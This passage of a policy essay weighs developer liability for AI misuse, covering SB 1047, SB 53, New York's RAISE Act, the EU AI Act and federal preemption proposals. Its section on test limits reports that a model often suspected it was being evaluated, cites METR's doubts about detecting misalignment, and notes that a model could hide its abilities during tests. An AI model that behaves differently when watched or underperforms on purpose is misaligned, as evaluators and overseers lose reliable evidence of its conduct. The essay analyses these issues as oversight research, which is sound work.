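A court might also struggle to tell what the model had contributed. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball pointed out that investigators often don't know which software a hacker used, let alone what the hacker asked a model to do. He feared that an ambitious prosecutor would bring a case on incomplete evidence and that one judge's poor ruling would become a national standard. In the same conversation, Calvin acknowledged that "reasonable care" was vague, which he considered both a flaw and an advantage, and said he expected government guidance to make it more specific.

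### What careful developers do

When probabilities are unknown, courts can look at what others in the same business do. Hand thought the custom of the harbor might decide whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night. But the Second Circuit's opinion also cites an 1843 decision that held the owners of a schooner liable after it broke loose in a storm with nobody aboard, even though leaving a vessel unattended was customary in that harbor. So following common practice helps a developer but doesn't fully protect it. SB 1047 similarly made a comparison with other developers' protocols relevant but not conclusive.

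In 2024, there was little industry practice to compare against. The largest developers had promised the White House, and later an international summit in Seoul, that they would test for serious risks. Bengio thought SB 1047 closely matched these promises, but he wanted them to be legally binding because he thought companies should not "grade their own homework".

Developers' practices have since become more specific. According to Ramakrishnan, most of the testing they have disclosed concerns cyberattacks, biological threats and models' ability to act autonomously. More recently, they have also promised to test for risks to children and to users' mental health.

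Some developers now restrict access to a model's most dangerous abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI started a program that lets people verify their identity to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work, and a further invitation-only program for some security researchers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer questions on certain sensitive topics.

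These examples partly answer Ng's complaint that nobody knew which protections would be appropriate. Developers and juries can now compare one developer's safeguards with its competitors'. The comparison is less useful for open-weight models, because most of these measures require the developer to run the model itself.

Ball worried that companies would grow complacent if such practices became official guidance. On The Cognitive Revolution, he imagined a state agency, with far less expertise than the developers, publishing generic advice to think about safety and mitigate risks. Companies would treat the advice as a checklist, and then a danger nobody had considered would cause a disaster. SB 1047 reduced this risk somewhat by requiring developers to design their own tests and letting a court consider how rigorous those tests were.

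### What tests can miss

A developer's ability to foresee misuse depends heavily on its tests, which are better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it. Ramakrishnan notes that a little fine-tuning or additional software can greatly improve a model's performance, and that people may discover the most effective methods only after its release. The developer of a closed model can then add safeguards or suspend users, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to get its assessment right before publishing.

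Models have also become better at recognizing tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model suspects during nearly every test that it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. The finding does not mean, however, that this model behaved better because of its suspicions.

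METR found similar limits when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of their training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion will become less reliable as its models improve.

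Both findings are about models misbehaving on their own, so they are more relevant to the engineer whose model accidentally causes a blackout than to the attacker who tells a model to cause one. For misuse, developers mainly need to test what the model can do once someone has got around its safeguards. That is easier to measure, though a model that recognized a test could in principle hide its abilities too.

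Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers would look hard enough for dangerous capabilities, and liability could discourage them further. If a company finds such a capability, a future plaintiff can use the finding to show that the company foresaw the harm, whereas a company that never looked can say it did not know of the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits alone, because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks of their own models. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

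SB 1047 required tests before release, so a developer that avoided looking for dangers would have broken the law and could not easily have used its ignorance as a defense.

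## Whether rules for users and applications are enough

Most critics of SB 1047 wanted the law to punish people who do harm with AI and to regulate the products they use, while leaving developers free to train and release models. SB 1047 instead gave developers duties that applied before any harm had occurred.

### Bans, deployment rules and criminal law

Ng wanted governments to ban particular harmful uses of AI, such as making deepfake pornography of people without their consent. A ban suits that harm well because the victim suffers equally whichever model the culprit used, and the police can often find the culprit. Banning apps built to undress people in photographs would also prevent few legitimate uses.

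Legislators had already started to pass laws on how people use AI. On August 8, 2024, the *Los Angeles Times* printed opposing articles about SB 1047 by Last and Paul Lekas, who handled public policy for the Software & Information Industry Association. Lekas opposed the bill and wanted to hold people accountable for using AI "for nefarious purposes". He cited laws in Indiana, Minnesota, Texas, Washington, California and elsewhere against intimate deepfakes and on AI in election advertising. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. The act also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim complains.

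Howard proposed regulating the deployment of AI systems but not the release of models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, he defined release as giving someone else a model's weights and code, and deployment as running a system that uses them. He argued that weights are just a list of numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects them to inputs and lets the outputs affect something. A regulator can test how a deployed system behaves, and whoever runs it can add human oversight, an appeals process and automatic monitoring.

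Howard's proposal would still have covered the largest companies. He counted ChatGPT as a deployment, as well as the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. He also included systems that a company runs only for itself. The proposal would mainly have benefited companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights.

Howard pointed out that small, simple models can also do serious harm. One of his examples was Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a government algorithm wronged thousands of welfare recipients. The critics had the better proposal for harms like this, because a rule about how governments make welfare decisions could have covered that algorithm, while a rule based on computing power would not have.

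Andreessen Horowitz relied more on criminal law. Its August letter contrasted laws aimed at AI technology with "penalizing bad conduct". It also credited American success partly to companies' freedom to research, develop and publish before their products reach the public. The firm objected that SB 1047 would bind developers even if they never sold a model. But a law that applied only once a model had customers would not address the risk that thieves steal it before then or that the developer's own staff misuse it.

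### Crimes that are already illegal

Simon Last, a cofounder of the software company Notion, disagreed in the *Los Angeles Times*. Last wrote that cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons were already illegal, so rules directed only at harmful uses would add little. Last argued that the law lacked "a way to prevent harm before it occurs". Andreessen Horowitz had also pointed out that such acts were already illegal, but concluded that the bill was unnecessary.

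Both newspaper writers used prescription drugs as an example. Lekas compared SB 1047 to halting production of a drug because someone took it illegally or overdosed. Last named drugs, cars and airplanes as products whose makers have to test them for safety. The example supports Last's argument better, because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new drug and a doctor decides who may have it, although patients can still misuse it. The example does support Lekas's argument against banning a useful model because a few people might abuse it.

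Punishment is usually enough when the police can find the culprit, the culprit has something to lose, and society can bear the harm that occurs in the meantime. Ordinary fraud roughly meets these conditions. Suppose a fraudster can make $10,000 and the police catch one such fraudster in 20. To outweigh the gain, the punishment must be as unwelcome as losing this much:

$10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $200,000

A prison sentence can easily be that unwelcome. If the police catch only one in 10,000 offenders, the figure rises to $100 million, and no realistic sentence will deter someone who makes this calculation. An attacker working for a foreign government may face such odds.

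The size of the harm also matters. Lawmakers can learn from the first few thousand deepfakes and improve the law, but if the first case is the release of a deadly pathogen, the improvement comes too late for its victims.

Criminal law can apply before any harm occurs, because attempts and conspiracies are crimes too. Police who learn about a planned attack on the grid can arrest the attacker before it causes a blackout. But someone has to notice the plan first, and the developer running the model may be the only outsider who can see what the attacker is asking the model to do. This is a reason to require the developer to watch for misuse, even if only the attacker deserves punishment.

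### Whether an attack passes through an application

If the grid attacker uses a developer's own service, a regulator can test whether the service refuses requests for attacks, whether the company checks its customers' identities, and whether anyone notices when an account scans hundreds of networks. Ng and Howard could support rules on these points, because the developer is also the deployer. For closed models, then, their proposal could lead to many of the same safeguards as SB 1047.

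If an attacker uses another company's application, the regulator's job is harder. The regulator can reasonably ask why a customer-service assistant is able to write attack code, but the attacker is more likely to choose a programming assistant, whose ordinary work is to read code, find faults and run commands. A rule for programming assistants would need tests of the model, which the model's developer is better placed to run than a small company selling the assistant.

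When an attacker has a private copy of a model, there may be no application until he builds one. Under Howard's definition, that makes him the deployer, and he will not submit his work for inspection. The spies who used Claude in 2025 wrote their own software to direct it but still depended on Anthropic's service, whereas someone with an open-weight model needs no outside service.

On June 19, 2024, two days after proposing to regulate systems, Howard (2024) admitted in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* that such rules "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". They would only prevent accidents by people trying to do the right thing. He still considered it impossible to guarantee that a model is safe before someone has built it into a system. Society therefore had to choose, he argued, between effectively banning the release of large models, which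 would leave direct access to a few big companies, and allowing release, which would give more power to good and bad users alike. He complained that no politician or sponsor had openly faced this choice.

That concession matters more than the hammer analogy because it identifies what society would gain and lose. Howard's example of the gain was a version of Qwen 2, a Chinese model, that someone had fine-tuned for about 0.03 percent of its original training time. The original model had called reports of Uyghur detention camps a lie, but the altered one described the detention of an estimated one million or more people. The same freedom to fine-tune a model also lets an attacker remove its refusals.

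Howard's choice is less stark than he suggested, because a developer can give defenders early access or withhold the weights of only its most dangerous models. But he is right that application rules have limits. Rules for models have a similar gap, since California could do little about a model published abroad. Howard noted that two of the strongest open models of 2024 came from China. Protecting the target helps whichever model an attacker uses, which is why American grid operators already have to meet cybersecurity standards. These standards apply to a particular industry, as Ng preferred, but they regulate the victim instead of the attacker or the developer.

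### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's veto message partly reflected the same view. He complained that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He thought it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

Regulating AI according to where it is deployed makes sense if the worry is that a utility will put an unreliable model in charge of its control room. It does not help much against someone who uses a model to attack a power station. The attacker can work from an ordinary computer at home without deploying the model at the power station, so a law could thoroughly regulate the utility's use of AI without applying to him.

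Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This fits poorly with his complaint about deployment. If some small models are dangerous, lawmakers need a better way to identify them, and the law might have to cover more models. Judging systems by where people deploy them would reduce the duties on large models without identifying the dangerous small ones.

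In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails as well as severe consequences for bad actors, rather than leaving everything to the criminal courts. He was therefore closer to Last than to Andreessen Horowitz on the need for prevention. He wanted any such rules to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Like the critics, he was concerned with how people use AI, but he never said whether developers should be held responsible for misuse, so he did not address the tool analogy.

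### California, New York and the European Union

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers. On September 29, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Much like SB 1047, it would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and made the law similar to SB 53.

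The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal concentrated on uses, and lawmakers added the duties for models during later negotiations. The table compares the main rules for developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU duties for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
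| What triggers the duties | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Largely as in SB 53 | Supplying a general-purpose model; stricter duties normally begin above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, disclose serious incidents | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents |
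| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 still counts training operations, which Newsom had criticized as a measure of danger. It also applies wherever people use a model, so it did not adopt his suggestion about high-risk environments. The biggest change was that developers' duties became lighter. SB 53 does not require reasonable care or outside audits, or prohibit a dangerous release. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a framework, breaking it or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it largely decides how cautious the framework should be.

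SB 53 also covers a narrower set of catastrophes. To qualify, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A blackout that caused $500 million in damage and few injuries would not qualify. A larger attack might not qualify either if a person closely supervised the model, because the law defines the cyberattack risk in terms of a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

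SB 53 partly rejects the tool analogy. It requires developers of the largest models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, which hammer manufacturers don't have to do, so California evidently does not regard these models as ordinary tools. But SB 53 leaves ordinary tort law to decide whether a developer is liable for misuse. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed rejected the analogy more firmly, because it would have made developers withhold some models because of what others might do with them. The amended law takes much the same position as SB 53.

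The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from misuse, wherever the model ends up. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities warrant it, which partly answers Newsom's worry about small models. The fines are far larger too. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. By making developers reduce the risk of misuse, the EU rejects the tool analogy as a reason to regulate only users and applications. But the fines go to public authorities, so these duties do not settle whether a developer must compensate a victim.

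The EU's experience also tests Ng's claim that applications are easier to regulate. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and managing critical infrastructure, and requires risk management and human oversight for them. These duties were to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

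European developers and their foreign competitors already have duties for general-purpose models, while most of the EU's rules for high-risk uses are still to come. The delay does not prove that regulating uses is a mistake, since the EU chose a long list of uses and businesses had lobbied for more time. But a regulator has to work out what safety means separately for hiring software, exam grading and power stations, which is harder than Ng's blender example suggests.

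### Federal efforts to protect developers

In the United States, the debate has moved from what a state should require to whether it may require anything. Andreessen Horowitz had already argued in 2024 that SB 1047 violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. Courts weigh such a burden against the law's local benefits, which the firm called "essentially nil". So its constitutional argument relied partly on its view that existing criminal law was enough. If Last was right that the bill would have prevented attacks, the benefits were larger than the firm claimed and its constitutional argument was weaker.

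The Trump administration published a framework for federal legislation on March 20, 2026. According to Engadget's *The White House proposes new AI policy framework that supersedes state laws*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development and from punishing AI companies "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States also could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists what states would keep, including general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers.

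The White House's AI framework comes closer than any other proposal to writing the tool analogy into law. It would let states regulate some uses of AI but not its development, and states could not penalize developers for their users' crimes. Because it only made recommendations to Congress, it did not itself cancel any state law. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that the framework did not address the most catastrophic risks, such as AI agents escaping human control.

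The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, likened the possible protection for developers to the statutory defenses of gun manufacturers. This comparison counts against the claim that developers only want the treatment the toolmaker Stanley already gets, because ordinary law protects Stanley without a special statute like the one for gun manufacturers. A developer might want such a statute only to avoid the expense of suits it would win, but the statute would also protect it from suits it would otherwise lose.

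In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) asks where a duty to design a product safely ends and liability for a user's conduct begins. California's SB 243, for example, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. A company without them has broken a clear rule, whatever its users do. But if a state required developers to keep monitoring for misuse and adapt their safeguards, a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for its users' behavior. Tran expects states would respond by writing narrower rules.

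In the grid attack, the attacker's crime is plainly a third party's unlawful conduct, but the victims could argue that the developer's failure to test the model or close a suspicious account was its own misconduct. If courts agreed, the federal protection would change little. If they disagreed, a state could no longer penalize even a very careless developer whenever the final act was someone else's crime.

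Some Republicans disagreed with the White House. Two days before it published the framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft bill of about 300 pages to turn Trump's executive orders on AI into law. The National Law Review found that the bill and the framework differed on developers' liability and Section 230.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would undergo audits twice a year,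 according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unlike the March framework, the draft accepts that the law should regulate how models are developed. It therefore rejects the analogy as an argument against regulating developers, but for three years only the federal government could regulate AI development.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's criticism

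On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted the tool analogy's claim that a maker cannot control what others do with its tool. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" and on how developers test them. This is too strong as a general statement, because misuse also depends on the attacker's skill, the target's defenses, and whether the developer has published the weights.

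Amodei had wanted compulsory testing since at least June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought Trump's executive order on AI should require tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The November essay went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its proposals:

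- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
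- A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A rule for applications could not address this danger, which would arise inside the developer's company before any customer had a product. The five proposals go well beyond SB 1047, which gave no agency the power to approve or block a model in advance. But none of them makes a developer pay the victims of misuse, so someone could support all five and still think the grid attacker alone should owe damages.

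David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

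Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since a $5 million audit is trivial for a developer spending $1 billion on training but ruinous for one spending $2 million. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. However, Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so Sacks's objection depends on how legislators define "frontier". If they set a high threshold, most custom models would be exempt. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about those models because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

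Sacks's criticism is about cost and competition, and it is equally strong whether or not a model resembles a hammer. In September he had accepted part of the opposing view. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he considered developers responsible for making their technology safe, though he thought the fears about AI were becoming "a panic". On this view, developers have a duty but the government need not enforce it. On September 29, the leading laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei objects that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

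Amodei and the administration also disagree about state regulation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to do more in most areas. The administration's March framework would instead prevent states from regulating AI development. It might therefore override California's SB 53, whereas Amodei's approach would allow the state to add a duty of reasonable care to that law.

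By early December 2026, Congress had adopted neither approach. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a new federal duty for developers would need substantial Republican support.
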